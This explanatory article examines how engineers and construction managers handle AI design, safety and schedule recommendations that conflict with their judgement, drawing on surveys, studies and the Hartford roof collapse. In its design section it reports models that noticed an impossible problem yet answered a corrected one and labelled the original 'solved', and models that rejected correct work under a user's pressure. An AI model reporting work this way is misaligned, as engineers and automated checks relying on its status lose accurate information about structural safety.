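# When AI recommendations conflict with professional judgement in engineering and construction management

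## What the software recommends and who decides

Engineers and construction managers have used computers for decades, mostly to check choices they had already made. An engineer picked a beam, and the program calculated whether it was strong enough. Newer software can also propose a layout of beams, predict when a crew will finish a floor, or raise an alarm when someone walks under a suspended load. An AI recommendation is a design, forecast, instruction or warning from software that learns from data or searches for options, given to a person who decides what to do with it.

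Professional judgement is a decision that a qualified person reaches from training, experience and knowledge of the particular project. When the software's recommendation conflicts with that judgement, the person can follow the software or act against it, which is called an override. Researchers have run only a few small studies of construction professionals in this position, so much of the evidence comes from engineering design or other fields.

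### Three kinds of recommendation

To design the floor of an office building, a structural engineer enters the column positions, the loads and the maximum beam depth. The software searches thousands of arrangements, and its design recommendation is the lightest one that passes the checks in the design code. The Institution of Structural Engineers' *Implementing AI in structural engineering* lists designing structural elements as one use of AI in the profession, along with finding the right code and assessing the condition of existing structures.

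Scheduling software that has learned from earlier projects might predict that the building's concrete frame will finish three weeks late, and suggest that the crews pour the east side first. In an article on AI in construction, the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) describes a working example from the contractor Bechtel, whose software divides a design model into packages of installation work. This takes minutes or hours, where planners used to need days or weeks. The planners then adjust the result.

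A safety warning is usually the shortest of the three. When a camera detects a worker without a hard hat, the system sends an alert to the safety manager's phone. Bechtel also uses a system of this type, supplied by Detect Technologies.

All three differ from a conventional calculation, which an engineer can go through line by line. For a beam resting on two supports under an even load, the largest bending moment is *wL*²/8, where *w* is the load per metre and *L* is the span. A load of 20 kilonewtons per metre over 8 metres gives 160 kilonewton-metres, and the engineer compares that figure with what the steel section can resist. If the answer looks wrong, she can go back to the load, the span or the assumption about the supports and find the line she disputes. Nobody follows every step of a large computer model of a tower by hand, but the equations are known, and a rough hand calculation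 should give a similar answer.

A forecast of "three weeks late" has no line-by-line derivation to check. The model behind it has many fitted numbers, and none of them represents the soft ground under the crane or the subcontractor who is short of welders. Some products list the factors that moved the prediction most, which helps, but the list doesn't show how the forecast was derived.

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, return the most probable continuation of a text and look nothing up, as Samsami explains in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Construction Projects*. A model can therefore state a code clause fluently without consulting the code. Samsami cites tests from law in which general-purpose models invented answers to between 58 and 88 percent of questions about US court cases, and commercial legal research tools did so on 17 to 33 percent of queries. Those tests date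 from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may do better. Samsami knows of no published figure for how often a tool misapplies a construction specification.

Professionals can still test a recommendation even when it is unclear how the software reached it, though some kinds are easier to test than others. An engineer can check a proposed floor with an ordinary calculation, and a safety manager can go and look at the worker concerned. A project manager can question the assumptions behind a forecast, but can't check whether it was right until the forecast date arrives.

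### Who holds which decision

Job titles and the boundaries between roles vary by country and contract. On a design-and-build job, for example, the contractor employs the designers. The usual division of roles is as follows.

| Role | Decision | Typical AI recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Client | What to build, the budget, the completion date | Forecast of cost or completion |
| Engineer of record | The structural design, which this licensed engineer signs and answers for | Proposed design |
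| Design checker | Whether the design passes review | Proposed design, or an automated code check |
| Project manager | Sequence, staffing and spending within the budget | Forecast or revised schedule |
| Contractor's site manager | Which crew works where today, and whether work starts or stops | Daily plan or safety warning |
| Safety manager | Site safety rules and inspections; in many firms, the power to stop work | Safety warning |
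| Software supplier | No decision on the project | None: the supplier provides the tool |

Before the project starts, the software supplier has already chosen the data used to train the model, the goal of the search and often the level of risk that triggers an alarm. If the goal is the lightest floor, the engineer will receive light floors, including ones that are awkward to build.

Many disagreements also involve more than one person. A project manager may want the lighter floor because it saves money, but the engineer of record distrusts it. The project manager can ask for another option but has no authority to approve the structure. In the United States, the engineer must be in responsible charge, which means personally directing and controlling the work he or she seals.

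### Four outcomes of a disagreement

A disagreement occurs when the person making a decision receives an AI recommendation but would, on their own judgement, do something materially different. An engineer who rounds a beam up to the next catalogue size does not disagree with the software in this sense, and neither does a manager who accepts a schedule without forming a view of it.

Suppose a crew has poured a concrete slab, and props underneath hold it up while it hardens. Software estimates the strength of the concrete from temperature sensors and recommends leaving the props in for two more days. The site manager thinks the slab is ready. There are four ways this can go:

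- **Followed and right.** The props stay, and the slab did need them.
- **Followed and wrong.** The props stay, the slab was ready all along, and the project loses two days.
- **Overridden and right.** The props come out, the slab was ready, and the project gains two days.
- **Overridden and wrong.** The props come out too early, and the slab cracks or sags.

The last two are opposites, but on site they can look identical for years. A slab that loses its props too early may hold with less margin than the code requires, or sag so slowly that nobody connects the sag with the props. Nobody can tell which of the two happened without seeing the same slab with its props left in, which is impossible. A design override has the same problem. If an engineer rejects a shallow beam and specifies a deeper one, the building stands, but it might have stood just as well with the shallow beam and less steel.

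Schedule forecasts are harder to check, because people react to forecasts they claim to reject. A project manager who dismisses a prediction of three weeks' delay may still add a Saturday shift because of it. If the job then finishes on time, the forecast looks wrong, though it may have been accurate when the software made it.

A day without an accident is almost no evidence of whether a safety warning was accurate. Suppose the software estimates a 2 percent chance of an accident during a task, but the site manager thinks 0.2 percent is closer. The manager goes ahead and no accident happens. That outcome was 98 percent likely if the software was right and 99.8 percent likely if the manager was right. It would take about 127 such days in a row before the evidence favoured the manager's estimate by ten to one. If the crew stops work instead and nothing happens, nobody can tell whether the warning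 was false or stopping prevented an accident.

Sometimes people can find out whether the software or the professional was right. An engineer can run both versions of a design through the same calculation, and a firm that records a schedule forecast without acting on it can later compare it with the actual dates. These cases are exceptions, and they require someone to have kept the rejected recommendation.

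### Too much reliance and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. An example of the second form is a safety manager who sees no alerts on the screen, skips the afternoon walk and so misses an open shaft outside the camera's view. Researchers have demonstrated the effect in experiments over four decades, mostly outside construction. According to Samsami, it grows stronger when checking takes effort.

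Better software may make this harder to avoid. Dan Reynolds, who leads AI work at the engineering firm Walter P Moore, told ASCE that a tool which is right 98 percent of the time only makes the other 2 percent more difficult to catch. In a frame with 500 members, 2 percent is ten wrong members. If the errors fall at random, an engineer who checks fifty members has a better than one-in-three chance of finding nothing wrong, and could learn from that to stop checking.

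Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement. For example, a planner might see one forecast turn out to be off by two weeks and ignore the next ten, even though the firm's records show that her own estimates are off by more.

Low trust alone does not show aversion, because it may be sensible to distrust an unproven tool. In *Enhancing Decision Support in Construction through Industrial AI*, Khanna, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) showed 19 people a demonstration tool for site managers that displayed a laser scan of a scaffold through a headset. Trust scored lower than the other qualities in their questionnaire, such as safety and accuracy. But ten of the 19 were students, and the study did not measure whether anyone turned down good advice.

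Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Suppose software recommends beams for a floor, but nobody has entered the load from heavy machinery that will sit in one bay. An engineer who rejects the beams for that bay and accepts them for the ordinary bays is relying on the software appropriately. A firm can't tell from an acceptance rate whether its engineers do this, because an engineer who accepts 95 percent of recommendations may be rejecting exactly the bad ones or may be rejecting good ones instead.

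### How widely the industry uses these tools

Estimates of overall AI use in building design and construction range from about a quarter to more than four-fifths, and much of that spread probably comes from differences in who was surveyed and what they were asked.

Storey, Sawhney and Pitman (2026), in *AI in commercial property and construction report 2026*, drew on 1,883 construction respondents worldwide for RICS, the surveyors' professional body. About two-thirds reported some use of AI in early 2026, up from just over half the year before. Most of this use was in early pilots, reported by 39 percent of respondents. Another 19 percent reported regular use in specific processes, and around 4 percent reported widespread or full use. Respondents ranked safety management among the areas where AI matters least.

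AGC's *Dampened Expectations* (2026) reports a survey of American contractors, answered by 951 members of the Associated General Contractors in November and December 2025. The headline figure of 61 percent combines firms that use AI with firms that plan to invest more in it, so it is not a usage rate. In the breakdown, 45 percent use AI for office work, 23 percent for estimating and 20 percent for design or preconstruction. In a later survey, AGC's *2026 Workforce Survey Analysis* (2026), 62 percent name scheduling among the areas where they expect AI to have the greatest impact on their firms, but this figure does not measure current use.

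Surveys of individuals give higher numbers. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) found that 63 percent of US workers in architecture and engineering occupations used generative AI for their jobs in the first quarter of 2026, up from 27 percent a year before. Among construction workers, the figure was 51 percent in the first quarter and 44 percent in the second, a drop that looks more like noise than a change in habits. Both series include workers who use a chatbot to draft an email.

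Reported AI use varies even more across surveys of professional groups. Arup's *Architects and engineers relying daily on AI to design cities and infrastructure* puts weekly use above 80 percent among engineers, architects and planners. In NCSEA's *A Transformative Era*, an undated survey by the US structural engineers' council, almost 30 percent report weekly or daily use. Plant & Civil Engineer's *AI Adoption in Construction Projects Surges* gives 75 percent for construction projects, based on a survey of project professionals. ASCE reports that a survey of 1,000 design and construction professionals by the software vendor Bluebeam found 27 percent. CIC's *AI adoption reaches tipping point across UK architecture* (2026) gives 74 percent for UK architecture practices, though only 17 percent of respondents agree that AI has made their designs better. As a baseline, the U.S. Census Bureau's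 *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 19.8 percent of all American businesses used AI in any function in early May 2026.

The lower figures, perhaps a fifth of firms, are the better guide to how many use AI for recommendations that an engineer or manager might override. Even that estimate may miss some firms. NCSEA's *Structural engineering report explores the future of AI adoption, workforce and teams* notes that firms commonly use the AI inside programs they already have, so a recommendation can reach an engineer even if the firm never decided to buy an AI tool. None of these figures measures how often professionals rejected the recommendations they received.

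### Where the software acts by itself

Most of the tools above only advise. Bechtel's planners change the work packages before a crew sees them, and an assistant built by the contractor Skanska only answers workers' questions about safety rules. Samsami draws the boundary by what the software is permitted to read and write. A program that can enter records in the project's document system or in the register of a bridge's condition is no longer just advising, even if it is marketed as an advisory tool.

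Errors can be harder to catch when one program relies on another's output. If one program rates a bridge deck and a second uses the rating to forecast repairs, an error in the rating can pass unchecked into the forecast, and the engineer who reads the forecast may never see the rating. Some site machines go beyond recommending and brake when a sensor detects a person in their path. The operator has no time to disagree, so the decision effectively belongs to whoever set the distance at which the machine stops.

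## Disagreements over a design

Software can generate a structural design by searching through options, predicting from past examples or drafting text. These methods fail in different ways, so an engineer who doubts a design needs to know which one produced it.

### How the software arrives at a design

To design the steel office floor in the earlier example, the software first needs a list of variables, the things it may change, such as the steel section for each group of beams. It also needs constraints, the conditions that every acceptable floor must meet, and an objective, the quantity to minimise or maximise. The problem might be to minimise the total weight *W*, subject to *M* ≤ *R* and *d* ≤ *D* for every beam. Here *M* is the largest bending moment in the beam, *R* is the moment its section can resist, *d* is the deflection (how far the beam sags) and *D* is the most it may sag.

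An optimiser can rarely try every combination. If a floor has ten groups of beams and each group can use any of thirty catalogue sections, there are 30¹⁰ possible floors, or about 590 trillion, so the optimiser searches only a small part of them. A genetic algorithm, for example, starts with a few hundred random floors and analyses each one. It drops those that are heavy or break a constraint, then makes new floors by mixing and slightly altering the rest. After many rounds it returns a ranked list of the best floors it has found. It may have missed a better one, but every floor on the list has passed the checks that someone wrote into the program.

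Each of those analyses takes time because the usual method, finite element analysis, divides a structure into small pieces and solves the equations for all of them together. To speed up the search, developers can run the full analysis on many examples and train a model, called a surrogate, to predict the result. A surrogate takes a fraction of a second because it doesn't solve the equations.

*Graph Neural Network Assisted Genetic Algorithm for Structural Dynamic Response* (2025) combined a graph neural network surrogate with a genetic algorithm on a very simple system, a single mass on a spring with a damper, and reports an average error of 15.31 percent for the surrogate. An error of that size does more harm in a search than in a single prediction. Suppose a floor would really sag 31 mm against a limit of 28 mm, but the surrogate predicts 15 percent too little. The predicted sag is about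 26 mm, so the floor passes. A floor that meets the limit can be rejected if the surrogate predicts too much. The search therefore tends to collect light floors whose deflection the surrogate underestimates, and engineers should run the full analysis on the finalists before choosing one.

A language model drafts a calculation, a drawing or an input file for analysis software from a written description. It might not search or analyse anything unless the engineer connects it to a solver. *Exploring the Promise and Potential Pitfalls of AI in Structural Engineering* (Clayton, 2026) gives examples of AI tools that structural engineers now use. They include chatbots trained on steel design guides and Asterisk, a program from the engineering firm Thornton Tomasetti that generates concept designs.

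### How accurate the tools are

Surrogates do well on structures close to their training examples. In *Mesh Graph Neural Network Framework for Accelerating Finite Element Simulation*, Kunz and Choudhary (2026) trained one to predict the stress in flat plates with holes, using 11 plate shapes for training and 7 others for testing. Its best score was above 0.97, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average. Conventional learned models scored between about 0.01 and 0.86 on the same data. These results come only from flat plates.

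*A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis* (2025) tested Llama 3.3 on eight beam problems. The model's answers reflected a broad understanding of the mechanics but were unreliable when it was given the same problem again. Results improved when the model wrote code for a solver to run.

Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models*, asked two general-purpose models to turn descriptions of 20 building frames into input files. For OpenSees, an open-source analysis program, Gemini 3 Pro got 79 percent right and GPT-5.2 got 18 percent. Neither produced a correct file for the commercial programs SAP2000 and ETABS. About half of GPT-5.2's OpenSees files ran without an error message, so roughly two-thirds of those that ran described the wrong frame. In one, a beam stretched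 from the leftmost column to the rightmost, across a bay where the building had fewer storeys.

The researchers' own system, which divides the work among several specialised models, averaged 98 to 100 percent. It handles only rectangular frames, and the descriptions followed a set template.

Both general-purpose models in that test are now old. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 newer models on 200 problems about trusses, which are frameworks of straight bars. Accuracy ranged from 64.5 percent to 97.0 percent, and GPT-6 Astra scored highest. The leading models did about as well on problems the researchers wrote as on textbook problems, so memorised answers probably don't explain much of the result. But these are student exercises, where someone has already decided the loads and supports. On a real project, disagreements between the engineer and the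 software are often about those decisions.

### Wrong inputs, omissions and unfamiliar cases

The simplest cause of a disagreement is a wrong input. *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (2026) names two typical errors by language models, confusing a beam's span with the total length and mistaking the direction of a load. Suppose two 8-metre beams stand end to end, each carrying 20 kilonewtons per metre. If the software takes the total of 16 metres as the span of one beam, it will calculate a bending moment of 640 kilonewton-metres instead of 160, because the moment grows with the square of the span. The engineer will probably notice a beam that heavy. If the software instead uses too short a span, the beam will be far too light, and the engineer could mistake it for a clever saving. In both cases, correcting the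 span and running the software again settles the disagreement.

Newer language models often notice a wrong input but may not report it to the engineer. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. In each pair, one version was sound and the other had been changed to make it physically impossible. One problem described a beam resting on ground that can push up but can't pull down. The beam's left end should lift by 3.49 mm, but the flawed version gave a gauge reading of 2.84 mm downwards.

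GPT-6 Astra marked that problem as one it could not solve. Claude Fable 5.1 noted the contradiction, set the gauge reading aside and returned an answer with the status "solved". Claude Sonnet 5 treated the reading as confirmation that the end had stayed down. Fable 5.1 and two other recent models failed to reject an impossible problem in 12 of 90 replies. Eleven of those replies mentioned the flaw, answered a corrected problem and still reported the original as solved. An engineer who reads the whole reply can catch this, but a program that reads only the status will pass the answer on.

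Engineers can also dispute an AI design because its inputs, though correct, are incomplete. In *What's the role of engineering judgement in the age of AI?*, Rustell (2026) imagines a geotechnical engineer reviewing an AI-designed retaining wall. The calculations are right and the code checks pass, but she distrusts the ground in the site photographs. She asks for more boreholes, and they reveal water that the original investigation missed.

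The story is an illustration, but the effect of water on a wall is easy to calculate. Dry, sandy soil behind a 4-metre wall might push with a force of about 48 kilonewtons per metre of wall. If water stands to the top of the same soil, the total force rises to about 107 kilonewtons per metre. The original calculation was correct for dry ground, so repeating it would give the same wrong answer.

Construction stages are also easy to leave out of an analysis. A steel beam and a concrete slab may be strong enough once they act together, but the beam must first carry the wet concrete by itself. If the software analyses only the finished floor, it won't show whether the beam could buckle during the pour.

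A surrogate can also be given every relevant fact and still be wrong because the case is unlike its training data. *A Hybrid GNN-FEM Framework for Phase-Field Fracture Simulation* (2026) compared two surrogates on a cracked plate with a hole, a shape outside their training examples. The surrogate trained only on data predicted that the crack would spread earlier than the full analysis showed, while the one with physical laws built into its training was closer to that analysis. Predicting that a crack will spread too early is an error on the safe side, but the same surrogate might predict it too late on another shape.

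*Responsible AI in structural engineering* (Plevris and Hosamo, 2025) describes a fictional city whose earthquake model was trained mostly on data from high-rise buildings in the centre. The model underestimates the risk to a rural bridge and a small hospital, and both suffer severe damage. An engineer could have raised this problem beforehand by asking the supplier what the training data contained, if the supplier was willing to answer.

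### When the dispute is about priorities

Sometimes the engineer accepts every number and still prefers another design. Suppose the software offers two versions of a floor:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Steel | 100 tonnes | 88 tonnes |
| Deflection | 20 mm | 26 mm |
| Limit on deflection | 28 mm | 28 mm |

Option B saves 12 tonnes of steel, Option A sags 6 mm less, and both are within the limit. To rank them, the software needs a value for *k*, the number of tonnes of steel that each millimetre of sag counts as. A then scores 100 + 20*k* and B scores 88 + 26*k*, and the lower score wins. The scores are equal when *k* is 2, so A is the better choice for anyone who would add more than 2 tonnes of steel to remove a millimetre of sag, and B is better for anyone who would add less. The right value of *k* depends on what the client wants from the building and is willing to pay for,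 so recalculating the floor can't reveal it.

Another reason the engineer may prefer A is that she thinks the software has underestimated the deflection by 10 percent. If she is right, B would sag 28.6 mm and exceed the limit, while A would sag 22 mm and pass. This is a disagreement about facts, which a better analysis could settle. "I don't trust B" could mean either objection, so it is worth asking her which one she has.

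A program that minimises weight under a 28 mm limit returns B and discards A. The engineer then sees one recommendation and may never learn what benefit another 12 tonnes would have brought. Rustell (2025), in *Could AI design a bridge?*, suggests asking for several designs instead, such as one that uses little material, one that is quick to build and one that tolerates variable soil. The assistant would set them out in a table that also shows what happens if the soil is weaker or stronger than assumed. Plevris and Hosamo warn that some goals are hard to put into such a comparison, and give the example of a high-rise where using less material lowers the cost but also the building's resistance to earthquakes.

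### Independent checks

In an independent check, a different person or method tests a result without reusing the original model's assumptions. The quickest test uses equilibrium, the rule that the forces on a structure at rest must balance. A beam carrying 20 kilonewtons per metre over 8 metres has a total load of 160 kilonewtons, so its supports must push up with a total of 160. If the support forces in the software's results add up to 150, part of the load is missing from them. This check takes a minute, but it can't detect a load that nobody entered, because that load is missing from both the total load and the support forces.

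A hand calculation tests more. For the same beam, the deflection at the middle is 5*wL*⁴/(384*EI*), where *EI* is the beam's stiffness. If *EI* is 63,000 kilonewton-metres squared, the deflection is about 17 mm. The real floor is more complicated, so the engineer shouldn't worry if the software gives 15 mm. If it gives 50 mm, she should look for a wrong span or support.

For a structure too complex for hand calculation, a second engineer can build another model. It matters that this engineer works from the drawings and not from the first model's file. Geng and colleagues' system can write files for three programs at once, and they note that engineers routinely compare results from different programs. But all three files come from a single interpretation of the description, so if the system misreads the span, all three programs will give the same wrong answer.

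A language model can help check engineering work, but the result depends heavily on how the engineer asks. Apostolakis and colleagues planted errors in neatly typed truss solutions, and the models found between 90.4 and 100 percent of them, which the researchers call an upper bound because real work is messier. They also showed the models correct solutions along with a message from a student who insisted that the work was wrong. Gemini 4 Argon rejected the correct solution on 1.6 percent of the problems it had solved itself, and GLM-5.3-Flash did so on 50 percent. The researchers didn't test the same solutions with a neutral message, so the student's insistence may not have caused all of these rejections. Still, if an engineer tells a chatbot that its beam design is wrong and it apologizes, the apology is very weak evidence about the design.

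Asking a model only whether a load is possible may work better than asking for a full answer. In a follow-up study, *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) asked for full answers about beams loaded beyond the point of collapse. Claude Opus 5 rejected only 1 of 20, even though it could calculate the relevant limits accurately in separate questions. When they asked only whether the load was possible, on a new set of designs, it rejected every impossible design and no possible ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash did the same on the beams it received. It is therefore worth asking "Can this beam carry this load?" separately from the request for a design.

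Of these checks, only measurement on site tests the structure itself. It can reveal a mistake that every model shares, but it comes late, when changing the design is expensive and people have reasons to explain away a bad reading.

### The Hartford Civic Center roof

The arena in Hartford, Connecticut, had a 91 by 110 metre roof supported by four pylons. The roof was a space frame, a three-dimensional grid of steel bars. Its design departed from standard practice to save money, and the engineers relied on a computer analysis that was advanced for its time to show that it was safe. *Another Look at Hartford Civic Center Coliseum Collapse* (Martin and Delatte, 2001) describes what followed, drawing on the 1978 report by the investigators, Lev Zetlin Associates.

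Workers assembled the frame on the ground, where inspectors found that some joints had sagged too much. They told the engineers, but no one acted. Workers then jacked the frame into place. Even before the roof deck went on, the measured deflection was twice what the computer analysis had predicted. The engineers replied that such differences between theory and reality were to be expected.

A subcontractor then found that the supports for the edge panels didn't fit because the frame had sagged. The project manager told him to deal with it or be responsible for the delay, so he cut some supports and remade others. A year after the roof was finished, a citizen complained that it looked unsafe, and the engineers and the contractor again assured the city that it was safe. The roof fell under heavy snow at 4:19 a.m. on January 18, 1978. The arena was empty, but about 5,000 people had watched a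 basketball game there a few hours earlier.

The investigators found that the computer model included the top and bottom bars and the main diagonals but left out the smaller bars between them, and that it applied the roof load only at the main joints. A fuller model would have exposed the instability. The outer top bars had bracing every 30 feet instead of the specified 15. A slender bar buckles at a load proportional to 1/*L*², where *L* is the distance between braces, so doubling that distance cuts the buckling load to a quarter. According to the Zetlin report, the top bars along the east and west edges were overloaded by 852 percent.

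The engineers had also estimated the frame's weight at 18 pounds per square foot when it was 23, but that error accounts for only part of the extra sag. In a simple elastic analysis, deflection grows in proportion to load, so using the correct weight would have raised the predicted deflection by about 28 percent. The measured deflection was 100 percent higher than predicted. Putting a number on the claim that "such differences are to be expected" would have shown that most of the gap was unexplained.

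Investigators disagreed about how the collapse began. A second firm blamed twisting of the compressed bars, a consultant for the architect's insurer blamed a weld at the scoreboard, and the design engineers disputed the Zetlin findings. But measurements had contradicted the analysis five years before the collapse, and the people who noticed had no authority over the design. Hoke (2020), ASCE's general counsel, faults the engineers for neither checking the program's results with their own calculations nor asking another specialist to do so. The city had also waived the outside review it usually required for projects of this size.

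Hartford is famous because the roof fell. Nobody has counted the roofs that sagged more than predicted and stayed up, so we can't use the case to estimate how often a measurement should overrule an analysis. It does show why Claude Fable 5.1's handling of the gauge reading is dangerous. The gauge had to be wrong in that test problem because the mechanics were correct by construction, but in Hartford the measurement was right and the model was wrong. An engineer needs to see such a contradiction before the software resolves it.

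### Whether engineers lose the ability to object

Engineers can object to a bad design only if they can recognise that it is bad. Rustell (2026) argues that they learn to do this through routine work under supervision, and that someone who has never checked a retaining wall by hand will struggle to find a subtle error in one that AI designed. In *AI Use in Structural Engineering Practice, and the Preservation of Engineering Judgment*, Prevatt (2026) expects judgement to weaken as firms divide their work into small tasks and automate them, because fewer young engineers will follow a problem from the first calculation to the finished building. A firm's results could look adequate for years while its engineers' judgement weakens. Both articles are opinion pieces, and neither measures a loss of skill.

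The usual reply is that automation frees time for harder work, including checking. Clayton makes this argument, and so does Rustell himself. In his 2025 article, Rustell puts analysis and calculation at only about 15 percent of the design process, against 55 percent for searching, writing reports and administration. He gives no source for these figures, and he runs an AI company. If they are roughly right, though, a firm could save a lot of time without automating any calculations, and its graduates would still get practice at them. The worry about lost skill applies mainly to tools that do the calculations. The argument also depends on firms using the saved time for checking, when they could just as easily take on more projects.

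The closest experimental evidence is a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 high school students, cited by Apostolakis and colleagues. Unrestricted access to GPT-4 improved results on practice problems but lowered scores by 17 percent on a later exam taken without it. A version with teaching safeguards largely removed the harm. Those students were learning something for the first time, so the result probably applies more to graduates than to experienced engineers. At the end of a statics course at Boston University, 84 percent of students agreed that they could judge whether an AI solution was correct, but this measured their confidence rather than their skill.

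The Hartford case also suggests that skill isn't enough. The engineers designed the roof in the early 1970s, so they had almost certainly learned to calculate by hand, but they didn't recheck the analysis when the measurements came in.

Rustell proposes that graduates do a manual check before they see the software's answer, and that junior engineers explain why an output is correct instead of just confirming it. Doing the manual check first also means the software's answer can't influence the engineer's estimate. However, the check adds time to every design, and Rustell offers no trial showing that either habit preserves engineers' ability to catch a bad design.

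## Disagreements over a schedule or forecast

Early scheduling software, like early structural software, did arithmetic that a person could check. Newer tools estimate how long the work will actually take or propose a different order for it, and a planner who doubts the result can rarely determine by calculation whether it is right.

### From arithmetic to forecasts

In the critical path method, a planner enters a single duration for each activity and lists the activities that must finish before it starts. Suppose cladding a floor takes 20 days and wiring it takes 12. Both can start today, and plastering, which takes 10 days, can start once both are finished. The software adds up the durations along each route through the work and finds that the longest, cladding and then plastering, takes 30 days. This is the critical path, and a delay anywhere on it delays the finish. The wiring has 8 days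 of float, which is how far it can slip without moving the finish date. If it slips by 11 days, the job finishes 3 days late.

*Bayesian-Monte Carlo Schedule Updating for Construction Digital Twins* (2026) points out that a schedule that gives each duration as a single number can't show how likely a delay is. Suppose five trades must all finish before an inspection, and each has an 80 percent chance of being on time. The schedule shows the inspection on its planned date, but if the trades' delays are independent, the chance that all five are ready is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent.

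Schedule risk simulation gives each activity a range of durations, usually estimated by people on the project. The computer draws a random duration for each activity from its range, works out the finish date and repeats this thousands of times. If 3,000 of 10,000 runs finish by the promised date, the estimated chance of meeting it is 30 percent. Some tools also use Bayesian updating to revise the ranges as the work goes on. If the first three floors each take 12 days instead of 10, the software lengthens its estimates for the floors above.

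A learned forecast replaces people's estimates with patterns from past schedules. During training, the model compares the planned and actual dates of each activity. Given a new project's schedule, it predicts a range of likely durations for each activity, and a simulation combines these into a range of finish dates. The London company nPlan sells such forecasts and says in *Prevent project delays months before they happen* that it has a collection of more than 780,000 past schedules. It says its models use the written description of an activity, numerical features and the activity's place in the network of dependencies.

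Other software generates the sequence of work. The Construction Index (2023) describes a six-week trial of a program from the American company Alice Technologies on the Colne Valley viaduct, part of Britain's HS2 railway. The contractors spent four weeks learning the program and describing the work in 17 "recipes", with 642 operational factors. The program then generated six million options in ten minutes, and the team explored nearly 1,400 scenarios, such as different mixes of crews. As with a generated floor design, the program can account only for the constraints that someone entered. If nobody entered the rule that lorries can't use the village road before 9:30, the fastest sequence may depend on lorries arriving at 8.

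Language models can draft a schedule from project documents. *CONSTRUCTA* (2025), which evaluated such a system on 4,340 activities from semiconductor plants, names three difficulties for these models: the dependencies between activities, changes in priorities or resources, and the preferences of experts. In *Model Performance 101* (2023), nPlan reports showing experts three generated pieces of schedule and one real one, and asking which was real. The experts chose a generated one about 80 percent of the time, close to the 75 percent expected from guessing. This is evidence that the generated schedules looked realistic, but not that anyone could build from them.

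### This project and past projects

When a planner disagrees with a learned forecast, their estimates usually rest on different evidence. The planner considers the specifics of the project, such as the ground, the crew and how long the client takes to approve drawings, while the forecast relies largely on how similar work turned out elsewhere. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who studied bias in planning, called relying on such results the outside view. Bent Flyvbjerg developed it into reference class forecasting, in which a team adjusts its own estimate to match the results of similar completed projects. The company nPlan says its own method uses more of the project's detail than reference class forecasting because it forecasts each activity separately.

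A planner may remember a dozen comparable jobs, mostly from one employer. A large collection of schedules covers far more, including jobs that went so badly that the people involved dislike discussing them. But a schedule file leaves out much of what the planner has seen. nPlan's *Machine learning* lists customers' questions, including why the software needs no data on people or materials and why it doesn't identify the potential cause of delay on an individual activity. RICS likewise warns that scheduling software often lacks information about site conditions and stakeholders' expectations, and holds the project manager responsible for keeping the schedule realistic.

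In *AI in Construction Management*, Vu, Rauf and colleagues (2026) interviewed the owner and managers of a Swedish power-line project. Most were optimistic about AI, but they doubted it could account for weather and regulation, and the managers on site warned against relying too much on its predictions.

Incentives also affect the planner's estimate. A contractor that bids 16 months for a job can lose it to one that bids 14, so its planner has a reason to believe that 14 months is achievable. Once the client has announced an opening date, the planner may work backwards from it and shorten activities until the schedule fits. A subcontractor who has to pay for finishing late has the opposite incentive, and may ask for 15 days to do 10 days' work. These people aren't necessarily lying. It can help to ask the planner what duration she would have given if nobody had promised a date.

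These pressures also affect the forecast, because it starts from the planner's schedule. If the schedules in the training data were typically too short, the model will learn to lengthen new ones. That correction suits a typical schedule but will be too large for one that already allows realistically for delay.

### From 140 days to 120

Suppose a planner allows 100 days for the foundations of a building. The software forecasts 140, because similar tasks with a planned duration of 100 days took 140 on average. The planner replies that half of the past overrun came from waiting for a permit, and that this project already has its permit. The average overrun was 40 days, so permits account for 20 of them:

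140 − (0.5 × 40) = 120 days

The permit explains only half of the gap, so on this argument the planner can defend an estimate of 120 but not the original 100.

Suppose she has no such fact and just feels confident about the job. The planners of the earlier tasks were presumably confident too when they estimated 100 days, and their tasks took 140. Unlike the permit, which rules out a delay that was common on the earlier tasks, her confidence doesn't distinguish this task from theirs. If she is confident because the crew is good, she may be able to show how much faster it works, for instance by showing that it finished its last six foundations 10 percent faster than the firm's other crews.

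A manager who reviews the adjustment can ask to see the permit, and should then ask how the planner arrived at "half". If permits caused only a quarter of the past overrun, the adjusted forecast is 130 days, and if they caused three-quarters, it is 110. If the schedule marked the permit as granted and the model already shortened its forecast for that reason, taking off another 20 days counts the permit twice. A planner who wants to get back to 100 days will look for reasons to shorten the forecast, so the manager should ask for reasons to lengthen it, such as a crane shared with the job next door. Even a well-argued adjustment can be wrong, and only field studies of adjusted forecasts can show how often such changes help.

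British transport guidance applies similar reasoning to costs. According to nPlan, the Department for Transport recommends adding 56 percent to the estimated cost of a rail scheme at an early stage and 30 percent at a late one. The department expects people to rely less on these additions as they understand and quantify the project's own risks.

A planner and a manager who disagree over whether to promise 120 or 135 days may have the same forecast but different views about risk. Both may expect the task to take 120 days on average, but it could easily take longer. If each late day costs the client far more than an early day saves, 135 days may be the better promise.

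### Evidence on accuracy

Much of the published evidence comes from nPlan and its clients, who have reasons to report good results. In its 2023 test, nPlan trained its model on 70 percent of its projects and tested it on the rest. The model's average error for an activity was 106 working hours, or about 13 eight-hour days, compared with 237 hours for a standard log-normal formula and 1,514 for PERT. But the test applied each formula in the same fixed form to every activity. In a real risk analysis, people choose a range for each activity, so the test did not compare the model with a planner's judgement. Because the split was random, the model could also learn from projects that finished after the ones it had to forecast, which is impossible in actual use.

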